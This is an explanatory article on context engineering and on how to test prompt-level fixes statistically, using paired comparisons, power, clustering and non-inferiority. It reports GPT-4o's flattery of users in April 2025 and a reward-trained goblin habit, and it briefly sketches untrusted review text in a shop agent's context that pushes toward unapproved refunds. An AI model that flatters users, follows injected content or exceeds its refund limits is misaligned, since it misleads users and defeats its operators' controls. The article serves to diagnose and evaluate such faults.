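# Context engineering and the testing of prompt-level fixes across models and domains

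## What context engineering is and what a prompt-level fix can do

Context engineering is the work of choosing, arranging and maintaining the text that a large language model receives when it generates a response. The model generates text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the sequence so far, then software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Training sets the model's weights, the parameters it uses to compute these probabilities, and they stay the same from one request to the next. The context, which is all the tokens the model receives for a given response, changes with each request.

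Developers also use the context to repair faults in a model's behaviour. A model may flatter its users, favour one group of job applicants over another, or take four paragraphs to answer a yes-or-no question. Adding, rewording or deleting a few sentences in the context often reduces such a fault. This kind of change is called a prompt-level fix, or a fix for short, and the fault it is meant to reduce is its target behaviour.

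In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, made the model noticeably more flattering, and OpenAI responded with both a prompt-level fix and a return to the previous model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the rollout on a Friday, changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages) late on Sunday night, and on Monday began to restore the previous model, which took around 24 hours. OpenAI credits the new prompt with quickly removing much of the harm but gives no figure. Because the old model was back so soon, it is hard to tell how well the prompt change worked by itself.

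### How a deployed system assembles a request

Suppose a customer of an online electronics shop types "Can I still send the headphones back?" into a chat window. A useful answer depends on the date of purchase, the shop's return policy and a way to look up the order. The harness is the software around a model that assembles its context, runs its tools and manages its history. It collects this material from several places, and the result might look like this:

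| Part of the context | Content in this case | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | "You answer customers of an electronics shop. Check the order before you promise a refund." | The developer |
| Examples | Two earlier questions, each with a good answer | The developer |
| Tool descriptions | One function that looks up an order, another that opens a return | The developer, through the harness |
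| Memory | A note from last month: this customer prefers short answers | An earlier session |
| Retrieved documents | The paragraph on headphones from the returns policy | A search over the shop's files |
| History | Two earlier turns, in which the customer gave an order number | The harness |
| User message | "Can I still send the headphones back?" | The customer |

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a programming harness in which one component takes in the query, a second selects material for the context, and a third cuts that material to fit a token budget before the model runs. A session manager then stores the outcome for the next turn.

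All the parts of the context reach the model as one sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, explains that each message has a role (system, user or assistant) and that a template joins the messages, usually with control tokens that mark where each one begins and which role it belongs to. These tokens differ between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B use different ones although both descend from the same base model, and Hugging Face warns that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. The system prompt is therefore text near the start of the same sequence, and any authority it has over the text that follows comes from the model's training.

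If the model's first output is a request to look up the order, the harness runs the look-up, appends the result and calls the model again with the longer context, so a single question can produce several contexts. An agent is a system in which a model uses tools in a loop. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) says an agent differs from a single call mainly in that its context grows, shrinks and changes as it works. The paper's definition of context engineering also covers untrusted content from users and tools. In the shop, that could be a product review containing the sentence "support always refunds this item", which would sit in the same sequence as the developer's instruction to check the order first.

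Harnesses also alter text before it reaches the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads standing instructions from files named CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the program joins all the files it finds instead of letting one override another, strips out certain comments, and delivers the result as a user message after the system prompt. It also keeps an index of notes from earlier sessions but loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever limit comes first. A correction added on line 201 of that index would not be loaded, so a lack of improvement would not show whether the correction works. The first step in testing any fix is to check that it appears in the assembled request.

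### Definitions, narrow and broad

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, published in September 2025, defines context as "the set of tokens included when sampling from a large-language model" and context engineering as the strategies for choosing and maintaining the best tokens while the model is in use. As a working rule, Anthropic recommends finding the smallest set of informative tokens that makes the desired outcome most likely. It favors a small set because models have been observed to recall information less accurately as the context grows.

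A broader and more formal scheme comes from Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*, who reviewed more than 1,400 papers. They write the context as the output of an assembly function:

C = A(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

The components are instructions, external knowledge, tool definitions, memory, state (the current situation of the user, the world or other agents) and the user's query. Examples have no symbol of their own and fall under the part of the survey that deals with instructions. The model, with weights θ, then assigns a probability to an output Y made of the tokens y₁ to y_T:

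P(Y | C; θ) = P(y₁ | C; θ) × P(y₂ | y₁, C; θ) × … × P(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁, C; θ)

Each factor depends on the whole context and on every token generated so far. A sentence in the system prompt can therefore shift the probabilities at every step of the answer, including steps unrelated to the fault the developer meant to fix.

Mei and colleagues define context engineering as the search for the functions that retrieve, select and assemble the components of a context to maximise expected reward over a distribution of tasks. The reward compares the model's output with an ideal output, and the context must fit within the model's length limit. Nobody solves this problem exactly in practice, but the formula is still useful because it includes both the model's weights and the distribution of tasks. A context that is best for one model and one set of tasks may therefore not be best if either changes.

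The survey divides the field into retrieving and generating context, processing it, and managing it, and counts memory systems and multi-agent systems as implementations. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) uses nearly the same division. Defined this way, context engineering includes almost everything a team builds around a model. That is too broad for testing one changed sentence, but it makes a good checklist of places where a fault may start.

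Prompt engineering is older and narrower than context engineering. Anthropic defines it as methods of writing and organising instructions, and describes it as a discrete task, whereas context selection recurs each time the software calls the model. In the survey's notation, prompt engineering treats C as one fixed string. *Context Engineering* (2026), a paper on agents in companies, distinguishes how to ask from what information the agent has when it acts. Both activities can be partly automated. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), for example, compares methods that generate and revise the context from data.

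Mei and colleagues draw another contrast that holds up less well. They associate prompt engineering with manual inspection of errors, and context engineering with systematic evaluation of each function. *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (2026), a memo from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, reports that "there are no unit tests for context engineering" and that, in practice, people judge a configuration by using it for a while.

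### How the term spread

The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents* traces the term "context engineering" to the prompt engineer Riley Goodside in early 2023. The term became popular within about a week in June 2025. Moda Labs' *Context Engineering*, a compilation of definitions, dates a post by Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, to 19 June, an essay by Harrison Chase of the software company LangChain to 23 June, and an endorsement by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, to 25 June. Manning's *Context Engineering*, a book that grew out of that surge of interest, credits Lütke with coining the term, but Goodside had used it earlier.

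The software developer Simon Willison (2025) explained the appeal of "context engineering" two days after Karpathy's post. He had hoped that "prompt engineering" would convey how complex it is to construct reliable prompts, but most people took it for a pretentious name for typing into a chatbot. Others saw the new term as marketing. In *Why "Context Engineering" Matters*, Breunig (2025) recalls a commenter who predicted that the skill would last a month. Breunig defends the term, though he told O'Reilly's podcast *Generative AI in the Real World* that it described what people were already doing. He argues for a new word because the user, the harness and the model can all now modify the context, while "prompt" suggests one person typing. His argument seems sound, and it matters when tracing a fault, because the sentence that caused it may not have been written by a person.

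### What a fix can do, compared with training and code

A fix changes C in the formula above and leaves θ unchanged. It can make a fault much rarer but cannot rule it out. Suppose a model opens 30% of its replies with praise, and an added instruction reduces that to 4%. A service that sends 100,000 replies a day would still send 4,000 with unwanted praise. *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* warns against phrases such as "ensure it does X" for this reason. A language model's output is probabilistic, so the developer has to decide how much human oversight the remaining failures need.

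A prompt-level fix also leaves the tendency in the model's weights. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that became noticeable with GPT-5.1, when mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. The company traced it to training for a personality option called "Nerdy", where a reward signal had favoured metaphors involving creatures. That option accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause. It therefore added an instruction against mentioning creatures to Codex, its programming agent. It also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, which can bring the goblins back because the model still has the habit.

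Training gives no guarantee either. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet as mentions of goblins became more common under that prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. Training also produced the flattery of April 2025. Changing the weights affects every context in which people use the model, which helps when the change is right but spreads the fault when it is wrong.

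Unlike an instruction in the prompt, a check in code runs outside the model. In the fictional shop, the developer could write "never refund more than 200 euros without approval" in the system prompt, or program the refund function to reject larger sums. With the instruction alone, an unusual conversation may still end in a refund of 900 euros. If the function has the check, the model may still promise the money, but the function will not pay it. Claude Code has both mechanisms. Anthropic describes its instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance with them, while the program enforces its settings whatever the model outputs. The program also runs hooks, which Anthropic defines as shell commands that run at fixed points, whether or not the model chooses to run them. GitLab's *Prompt Engineering Guide* similarly advises the company's developers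 to use ordinary code for tasks that it can do efficiently.

Checks written in code can enforce only what code can recognise. A program can count words, compare a sum with a limit or reject an answer in the wrong format, but it cannot easily tell deserved praise from flattery. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, from August 2024, describes a replacement for the prompting and repeated requests that developers had relied on to get output in a required format. OpenAI constrained the output in software and trained a new model on complicated formats. That model matched the format in 100% of OpenAI's tests, against less than 40% for an older model. Because the model and the constraint were both new, the comparison does not show how much the constraint contributed. Output in the correct format can also still contain false values. When a hook needs judgement, Claude Code can pass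 the decision to a model, which makes the check probabilistic again.

| | Prompt-level fix | Further training | Check in code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | Little to write; extra tokens in every later request | Hardware, data and expert time; no extra text per request | Programming time; usually little per request |
| Speed | Takes effect with the next request | Hours or days for fine-tuning, longer for a new model | Depends on the rule |
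| Reversibility | Delete the text | Restore earlier weights; around 24 hours for OpenAI in April 2025 | Switch the check off |
| Reliability | Shifts probabilities in contexts that contain the text | Shifts probabilities in all contexts, sometimes unintended ones | Firm for what the code can recognise, absent for the rest |

A 60-token instruction adds little to the cost of one request, but it adds 60 million tokens over a million requests, and *Context Engineering* points out that every token costs money and takes time. Deleting the instruction also doesn't fully reverse its effects, because a conversation already under way still contains the replies the model produced while the instruction was in place.

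An earlier Anthropic guide to prompt engineering listed the advantages of prompts over fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data). Prompts need no high-end processors and little or no labelled data, show results almost at once, and are readable, so a developer can see what information the model received. These points are hard to dispute, but the guide also asserted, without measurements to support it, that prompts "usually work across versions without changes". A later version of the guide, *Prompt engineering overview*, omits the comparison but keeps the caution that prompting is not the best answer to every failed evaluation.

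### The main kinds of fix

The most direct kind of prompt-level fix is a prohibition. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* reproduces the line in Codex, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for creatures that are unambiguously relevant to the query. A prohibition is easy to check against outputs, but it covers only what its author thought to list, and OpenAI had to investigate to find that raccoons and pigeons belonged there.

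A stated principle covers more cases and leaves more to the model's judgment. A principle against flattery might read: "Judge the customer's plan on its merits, and name the biggest problem first." Anthropic recommends wording that falls between brittle if-then rules and guidance too vague to act on. Only trials can show where that middle lies for a particular model.

Developers also assign roles. "You are an auditor who reviews expense claims" may make the model's tone sceptical even though the prompt never mentions scepticism. In an example from Hugging Face, a single sentence giving the model the role of a pirate makes it answer a question about eating helicopters entirely in pirate talk, including the spelling. A short role instruction can therefore have many effects, and the developer may want only one of them.

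Examples show the model how to respond. To make the shop's assistant less wordy, its developer could include a question about delivery times with a one-sentence reply. Anthropic recommends a small, varied set of typical cases and warns against a long list of exceptions. The model may also pick up unintended features of the examples, such as their subject or the order of the answers.

A reminder repeats or adds an instruction later, close to where the model will use it. For example, when the index of notes in Anthropic's Claude Code nears its size limit, the program inserts a message telling the model to shorten the index. If the index stays too long, the program's code enforces the limit at the next load by dropping everything past it.

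Retrieved evidence gives the model facts instead of instructions. If the shop's assistant keeps inventing a 60-day return period, the developer can have the harness fetch the relevant paragraph of the policy and put it before the question. This helps when the fault comes from missing information, but it does little if the model already has the right paragraph in its context and still agrees with a customer who misstates the policy.

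The last kind of fix is removing text, which is the only kind that shortens the context. Developers easily overlook it because their natural response to a fault is to add text. Willison's *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* reproduces the prompt in use when the model was flattering users in April 2025. It told the model to "adapt to the user’s tone and preference" over the course of a conversation. An OpenAI employee quoted there blamed the system message for unintended effects, while the company's later account mainly blamed several changes in training. These explanations could both be true, and only an ablation, removing that one line and measuring what changes, could have shown how much each contributed.

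### The questions a test must answer

Anthropic advises developers to begin with a minimal prompt and add instructions and examples in response to the failures they observe. This is sensible, but it is also how a system prompt fills up with fixes that developers checked on little beyond the case that prompted each one. Anyone who wants to rely on a fix must answer three questions.

The first question is whether the fix works on the model and tasks the developer wrote it for. A few better replies are weak evidence, because the same model can give a good reply on one run and a bad one on the next, even with the same context. The test has to compare how often the target behaviour occurs with and without the fix.

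The next question is whether a fix also works elsewhere, which in the survey's terms means with new weights, a new distribution of tasks, or other components in the context. *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* reports that shared configurations work much better within a team than between strangers, because the sharer's and receiver's circumstances have to be as similar as possible. This is one practitioner's experience, not a measurement, but it conflicts with the assumption that good wording transfers regardless of circumstances.

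A fix may also change behaviour it was not meant to change. An instruction against flattery, for example, may make a model colder or more inclined to find fault with work that has none. OpenAI's April update shows how such a change can get through review. Its evaluations generally looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the new model, but none of the deployment evaluations tracked flattery. Some expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluation and trial results and launched it.

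## Stating the claim and working out how many test cases it needs

Suppose the electronics shop's assistant tends to agree with customers who misstate the returns policy. The policy paragraph in its context allows 30 days, but when a customer writes "I have 60 days to send these back, right?", the assistant confirms 60. The developer adds a sentence to the system prompt: "If a customer's account of the policy differs from the policy text, correct it and quote the text." The next ten conversations go well, and the developer wants to report that the fix works.

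That statement omits how often the assistant failed before, which model it ran on, and how much worse it may now be at other tasks. The developer should settle these points before the test, because afterwards it is easy to find some measure on which the new prompt did better.

### The parts of a testable claim

A testable version of the shop's claim could look like this. The figures here and in the worked examples below are invented, and "points" means percentage points.

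| Part of the claim | In the shop's case |
| --- | --- |
| Target behaviour | The reply confirms or acts on a false statement about the policy while the correct paragraph is in the context |
| Baseline | The same assembled request without the added sentence, on the same model version and settings |
| Models and domains | One named model version; written questions in English about returning electronics |
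| Smallest useful gain | 5 points fewer failures |
| Non-inferiority margin (the largest loss on another measure that the developer accepts) | 3 points fewer replies that fully answer the customer's question |
| Decision rule | Keep the sentence if the 95% interval for the gain lies wholly above 5 points and the 95% interval for the loss of quality lies wholly below 3 |

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of public bodies in nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators define precisely what they are measuring before running any tests. They should also list what the definition excludes and measure its components separately. In the shop, the developer should count replies that ignore the customer's mistake separately from replies that confirm it, because the added sentence may only turn one kind into the other.

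The network wrote its guidance for tests of capability. It leaves out "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as agreeing with false statements. The advice on definitions carries over easily to these tests, but the advice on adjusting a prompt until the model performs at its best does not, because a fix has to work in the context that real requests produce.

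The baseline differs from the version being tested by one sentence. Everything else in the request stays the same, including the retrieved paragraph and the conversation history, and the same grader has to score both versions. A developer who suspects that any extra mention of the policy would help can add a third version with a neutral sentence, such as "The returns policy appears below."

The claim should cover only the models and domains tested. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) collected 22,500 responses from five models to prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish at different levels of politeness. Polite prompts raised average quality by up to 11%, but the best style differed by language: courteous or direct in English, deferential in Hindi, and assertive in Spanish. "Polite prompts improve answers" would therefore be too broad a claim. The study collected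 only one response for each combination of its 1,500 prompts, five models and three kinds of conversation history, so some of the differences may be variation between runs.

The developer also has to decide whether the claim concerns only the cases in the test or all cases like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs a wider interval because it has to account for chance in which questions ended up in the set. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The shop's developer wants generalized accuracy, because the prompt will have to handle new messages rather than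 the ones in the test.

### The success threshold

Because results vary from run to run, the claim must also include how often the model has to be right. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested how much this choice matters. Their method is still useful, but the scores are out of date because they used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which were not the most advanced models even in March 2025.

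The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at doctoral level. Meincke and colleagues asked each question 100 times under each of four prompts. The baseline prompt included a line that prescribed the format of the answer, and a second version left that line out. The other two opened with "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question". A question then counted as passed if the model got it right in all 100 runs, in at least 90, or in at least 51. The format line had these effects on the share of questions passed, with 95% intervals in brackets:

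| Correct runs required | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 of 100 | +8.6 points (4.0 to 13.6) | +12.1 points (5.6 to 18.2) |
| 90 of 100 | +5.6 points (0.0 to 11.1) | +10.1 points (4.0 to 16.2) |
| 51 of 100 | +1.5 points (−4.5 to 7.6) | −1.5 points (−7.6 to 4.0) |

A developer who needed the right answer every time would have kept the line, but one who took the majority of several answers would have seen no reason to. The line seems mainly to have made the models more consistent on questions they could already answer. Meincke and colleagues conclude that formatting is "consistently important", which fits the results at the stricter thresholds much better than those at the 51% threshold.

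They also report that neither model beat the 25% baseline for random guessing when a question counted as correct only if the model got it right on all 100 runs. That comparison is harsh, because someone who guessed afresh on every run would almost never get a question right 100 times in a row. The 25% baseline is fair only for someone who guesses once per question and repeats that answer.

The results on politeness are relevant to the shop's ten good conversations. With GPT-4o, switching between "Please" and "I order" changed the share of correct runs by 61 points on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. A developer who had tried only a few questions could therefore have reported a large effect in either direction. Averaged over all 198 questions, the two wordings did not differ significantly at any threshold. With GPT-4o mini, however, "Please" did 6.6 points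 better at the 51% threshold.

Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, found a similar pattern when they ran each question ten times on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Rude prompts significantly lowered accuracy on some humanities tasks for the GPT and Llama models, but most of these effects lost significance when they pooled the tasks within each domain. They contrast this with an earlier experiment by Dobariya and Kumar, in which GPT-4o scored 84.8% with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones. That experiment had 50 base questions, so the four-point difference amounts to two questions.

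The right threshold depends on how people will use the answers. If the shop honours whatever its assistant promises, each false confirmation costs money and a strict threshold makes sense. But any threshold discards information. If a case needs 90 correct runs to pass, one that improves from 89 to 91 counts as repaired, while one that improves from 52 to 89 counts as unchanged. The failure rate over all runs avoids this problem and is usually the better main result. Where single failures are expensive, the share of cases that never fail is a useful second figure.

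### A worked example with 200 cases

Suppose the developer writes 200 messages in which a customer misstates the policy, and runs each one once without the added sentence and once with it. The assistant fails on 40 messages without the sentence and on 18 with it.

| | Passes with the fix | Fails with the fix | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes without the fix | 154 | 6 | 160 |
| Fails without the fix | 28 | 12 | 40 |
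| Total | 182 | 18 | 200 |

The fix repaired 28 cases and 6 others newly failed. To estimate the gain, score each case +1 if it was repaired, −1 if it newly failed and 0 if the result stayed the same. The average of these scores is the gain:

(28 − 6) / 200 = 0.11, or 11 points

The uncertainty depends on how much the scores vary between cases:

variance = (28 + 6) / 200 − 0.11² = 0.17 − 0.0121 = 0.1579

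standard error = √(0.1579 / 200) = 0.0281

95% interval = 0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.0281 = 0.055 to 0.165

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate from 200 cases and the true value. A 95% interval is calculated so that, if the test were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting intervals would contain the true value. Here the interval runs from 5.5 to 16.5 points.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired calculation whenever two versions answer the same questions. Some messages are hard for the assistant with or without the added sentence, and taking the difference within each pair removes the effect of that shared difficulty. If the developer treated the 20% and 9% as coming from separate sets of 200 messages, the interval would widen to 4.2–17.8 points.

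Only the 34 cases where the two versions gave different results help show which is better. If the fix made no difference, each of these cases would be equally likely to favor either version. A split at least as uneven as 28 to 6 would then occur about twice in 10,000 tests, so chance is a poor explanation of the gain.

The fix meets the first condition of the decision rule, since 5.5 is just above the required 5. That was partly luck, because with a true gain of 11 points, a test with 200 pairs would meet this condition only about 57% of the time. Raising that probability to 80% would take about 340 pairs. Showing only that the gain is above zero would take about 100.

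The developer should report the number of newly failing cases as well as the net gain, because a net gain in the test can become a net loss in real use. In the example, the fix repaired 70% of the failures and broke just under 4% of the successes. If real customers triggered the fault in only 2% of such conversations and both rates stayed the same, the fix would repair 1.4 cases in every 100 and break 3.7. With a single run per version, the developer also can't rule out that the six new failures are ordinary variation between runs.

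### How many cases a quality check needs

The second condition in the decision rule concerns quality, and it needs far more cases because the difference to be detected is smaller. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size, and 80% is a common target. Miller gives this formula for the number of paired cases:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

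Here δ is the smallest difference the test should detect. The two z values are from the normal distribution: 1.96 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 for 80% power. ω² is the variance across cases of the true difference between the two versions. σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances between runs of the same case under each version, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per case. With one run per version, the bracket equals the variance of the difference between paired scores, which for pass-or-fail results is the share of disagreeing pairs minus δ².

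Suppose 70% of replies fully answer the customer's question without the fix, and the developer wants to detect a fall to 67%. If 10% of pairs disagree:

n = 7.85 × (0.10 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 864 pairs

If the two versions answer separate sets of messages, the variances of both rates count in full:

n = 7.85 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² ≈ 3,760 cases per version

The paired test takes about 1,730 replies and the unpaired one about 7,520. The saving depends on the share of pairs that disagree, which the developer can estimate from a small pilot. If 20% of pairs disagree, the paired test needs about 1,740 cases. Halving δ roughly quadruples the number needed in either design.

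Miller's example also aims to detect a 3-point difference with 80% power, but it makes different assumptions about the variance and needs 969 questions. He suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. Most developers won't write 1,000 cases to test one sentence, but they can accept a wider margin, reuse an existing set of cases for the quality check, or state that the test could not detect a loss of 3 points.

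### Why "no significant drop" does not show "no drop"

Suppose the developer checks quality on 200 messages anyway. Without the fix, 140 replies fully answer the question, and with it, 136 do. The fix made 11 replies worse and 7 better. The estimated loss is 2 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 6.1 points to a gain of 2.1. Because the interval includes zero, the developer could truthfully report no significant drop in quality, but the data are also compatible with a loss of 6 points, twice what the shop will accept.

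A test of this size would usually miss the loss it is meant to catch. With 200 pairs, 10% of which disagree, a true loss of 3 points produces a significant result only about 27% of the time. Running fewer cases makes a finding of "no significant drop" more likely, whatever the fix does.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by having the developer assume that the fix does unacceptable harm until the whole interval lies on the safe side of the margin. Under this rule, the result from the 200 messages is inconclusive because the interval extends past a 3-point loss. With 4,000 pairs and the same rates, the interval would run from a loss of 1.1 points to 2.9. The fix would then pass even though the drop would be statistically significant.

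| What the test should show, with 80% power | Assumptions | Cases needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The fix reduces the fault at all | True gain 11 points, 17% of pairs disagree | About 100 pairs |
| The gain exceeds 5 points | The same | About 340 pairs |
| Quality has fallen | True loss 3 points, 10% of pairs disagree | About 860 pairs |
| The loss of quality is below 3 points | No true loss, 10% of pairs disagree | About 870 pairs |
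| The loss of quality is below 3 points | True loss 1 point, 10% of pairs disagree | About 1,960 pairs |

The last row is the one to plan for if the developer expects the fix to have a small downside, as many instructions probably do.

The margin also has to account for losses that add up across fixes. If a developer allows each fix to lose 3 points and adds five fixes, the system could lose up to 15 points without any single test failing. Periodically comparing the complete prompt with an earlier version would reveal the accumulated loss.

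Cai and colleagues read an interval that includes zero as a sign that the data do not support a meaningful difference, and they conclude that current models are broadly robust to tone. But a claim of robustness requires setting a margin for the largest difference that would be negligible, then showing that the whole interval falls within it. Their significant effects were all in humanities tasks, which had 204 to 500 questions each, while the science tasks had 135 to 152. The smaller samples may partly explain why the science tasks showed no significant effects.

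### Repeated runs of the same case

Miller divides the variance of a score into variation between questions and variation between runs of the same question. Running each question several times reduces only the second part. In his example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two runs per question cut the total variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

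Repeated runs still help a lot when the set of cases is small. On an evaluation of 198 questions, under Miller's assumptions, going from one run per version to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. The developer must average the runs for each case before computing the standard error across cases, because treating 200 cases with ten runs each as 2,000 independent results makes the interval too narrow.

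Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token, to reduce variation between runs unless the developer will also deploy the model at that temperature, because the change alters the model's behaviour and can shift its average score. Lowering it also may not remove the variation. Meincke and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and still found many questions that the models answered correctly on some runs and wrongly on others.

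Repeated runs also distinguish two kinds of failure that look the same in an average. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which drew on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, points out that one system may fail on the same tasks every time while another, with equal accuracy, fails on different tasks in each run. A developer can find and repair the first system's failures, but the second system's are much harder to identify. The comment responds to a draft of voluntary practices that the US agency opened for comment in January 2026 with the notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton group wants repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and used five runs per task in its own work.

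The simplest way to use repeated runs when testing a fix is to compare the baseline with itself. A message on which the assistant fails half the time will give different results in half of all pairs of runs, even if the context is identical. If two sets of baseline runs disagree on 12% of the 200 messages, a 17% disagreement between the baseline and the fix is mostly noise, and any individual repaired or broken case is weak evidence of the fix's effect.

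### Clustered cases

The calculations so far assume independent cases. Developers often produce test cases by taking a few situations and varying the product, the name or the wording, and the results for such variants tend to rise and fall together. The design effect, a standard formula from survey research, gives the factor by which this increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of variants per situation, and ρ measures how similar results are within a situation, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

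Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked this formula on real evaluation results. One data set contained a small mathematics model's answers to school mathematics problems generated from templates. The score typically varied by 2.7 points between draws of 100 problems from 100 different templates, but by 9.2 points between draws of 10 variants from each of 10 templates. With the 10 templates, an ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only about half the time, because its width hardly changed even though the scores varied much more.

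Clustering mattered much less for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects. Forty tasks from two projects were about as informative as 26 tasks picked at random. Developers can estimate ρ from a pilot or from earlier results on the same cases, and Qiu found such estimates accurate enough to plan with.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which are calculated using the similarity within groups in the test data. On a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. But the method needs a fair number of groups. Qiu's closest equivalent resampled whole templates, and with only 10 templates, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time.

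For a paired test, ρ has to describe the differences between the two versions' scores, not the scores themselves. Pairing may already have removed much of the similarity, so Qiu's values may be too high for testing a fix. Suppose the shop's 200 messages were 20 situations with 10 variants each. With ρ at 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, and the interval for the 11-point gain widens from 5.5–16.5 points to 1.8–20.2. With ρ at 0.5, the interval would include zero. Writing 200 separate situations takes longer, but they provide several times as much information.

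### Small samples and rare failures

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent results follow a normal distribution. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object that many evaluations have too few cases for the theorem to be reliable. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and even less often with smaller samples. Neither clustered standard errors nor the paired version of the formula solved the problem in small samples.

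They recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions that most statistical software includes, or Bayesian intervals, which start from a range of plausible values and update it with the data. Their simulations drew the true values from the distribution the Bayesian method assumed, which favours that method. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the normal ones.

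The choice hardly matters for the shop's main result, where a Bayesian interval for the 200 pairs runs from about 5 to 16.5 points, almost the same as before. The choice matters much more when failures are rare. If the assistant passes all 20 cases in a small test, the normal formula gives a failure rate of 0% with an interval of zero width, which would mean that 20 cases had proved the fault impossible. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 0% to 16%.

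A larger test without failures supports a stronger claim, though still a limited one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so a developer who saw no failures can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. For n runs without a failure, this upper limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such runs.

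These runs have to be independent. Running thirty messages ten times each does not give 300 independent runs, since a kind of message not among the thirty may fail every time. For failures that are both rare and serious, such as a refund of 900 euros without approval, adding a check in code usually takes less work than running a test large enough to show that an instruction suffices.

### Many comparisons

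A developer who checks a fix on several models, tasks and quality measures soon has 20 tests. If the fix changes nothing and the tests are independent, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the tests are related, the chance is lower but still well above 5%.

Cai and colleagues made three comparisons of tone for each of three models on each of six tasks, 54 in all, and called a difference significant when its 95% interval excluded zero. Two or three such differences would be expected even if tone never mattered. In the experiment by Meincke and colleagues, the 6.6-point advantage of "Please" on GPT-4o mini was one of 18 comparisons among the prompts without the format line. Its p-value was 0.006, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in 6 of 1,000 tests. The usual correction, called Bonferroni,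 divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 18 tests this requires a p-value below 0.0028, so the advantage is not significant after correction. Meincke and colleagues also list 20 large differences on single questions without correction, and 17 of them remain significant after a correction for all 198 questions. The wording did change the answers to those questions, although nobody could have predicted which ones.

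Correcting for 20 tests makes the threshold stricter, which nearly doubles the number of cases each test needs for 80% power. Naming one main measure in advance requires fewer cases. For the shop's assistant, that measure is the rate at which it confirms false statements, and the developer can then treat any other improvement as a reason for a further test.

Non-inferiority checks have the opposite problem when a fix has to pass all of them. Adding checks doesn't make a harmful fix more likely to pass, because failing any one check rejects it, but a harmless fix may easily fail. If each of 20 independent checks has an 80% chance of passing a harmless fix, the chance that the fix passes all 20 is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 2.3 times as many cases per check. A developer with a limited budget does better to check for a few serious losses, with enough cases for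 each.

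## Tuning the fix without fitting it to the test

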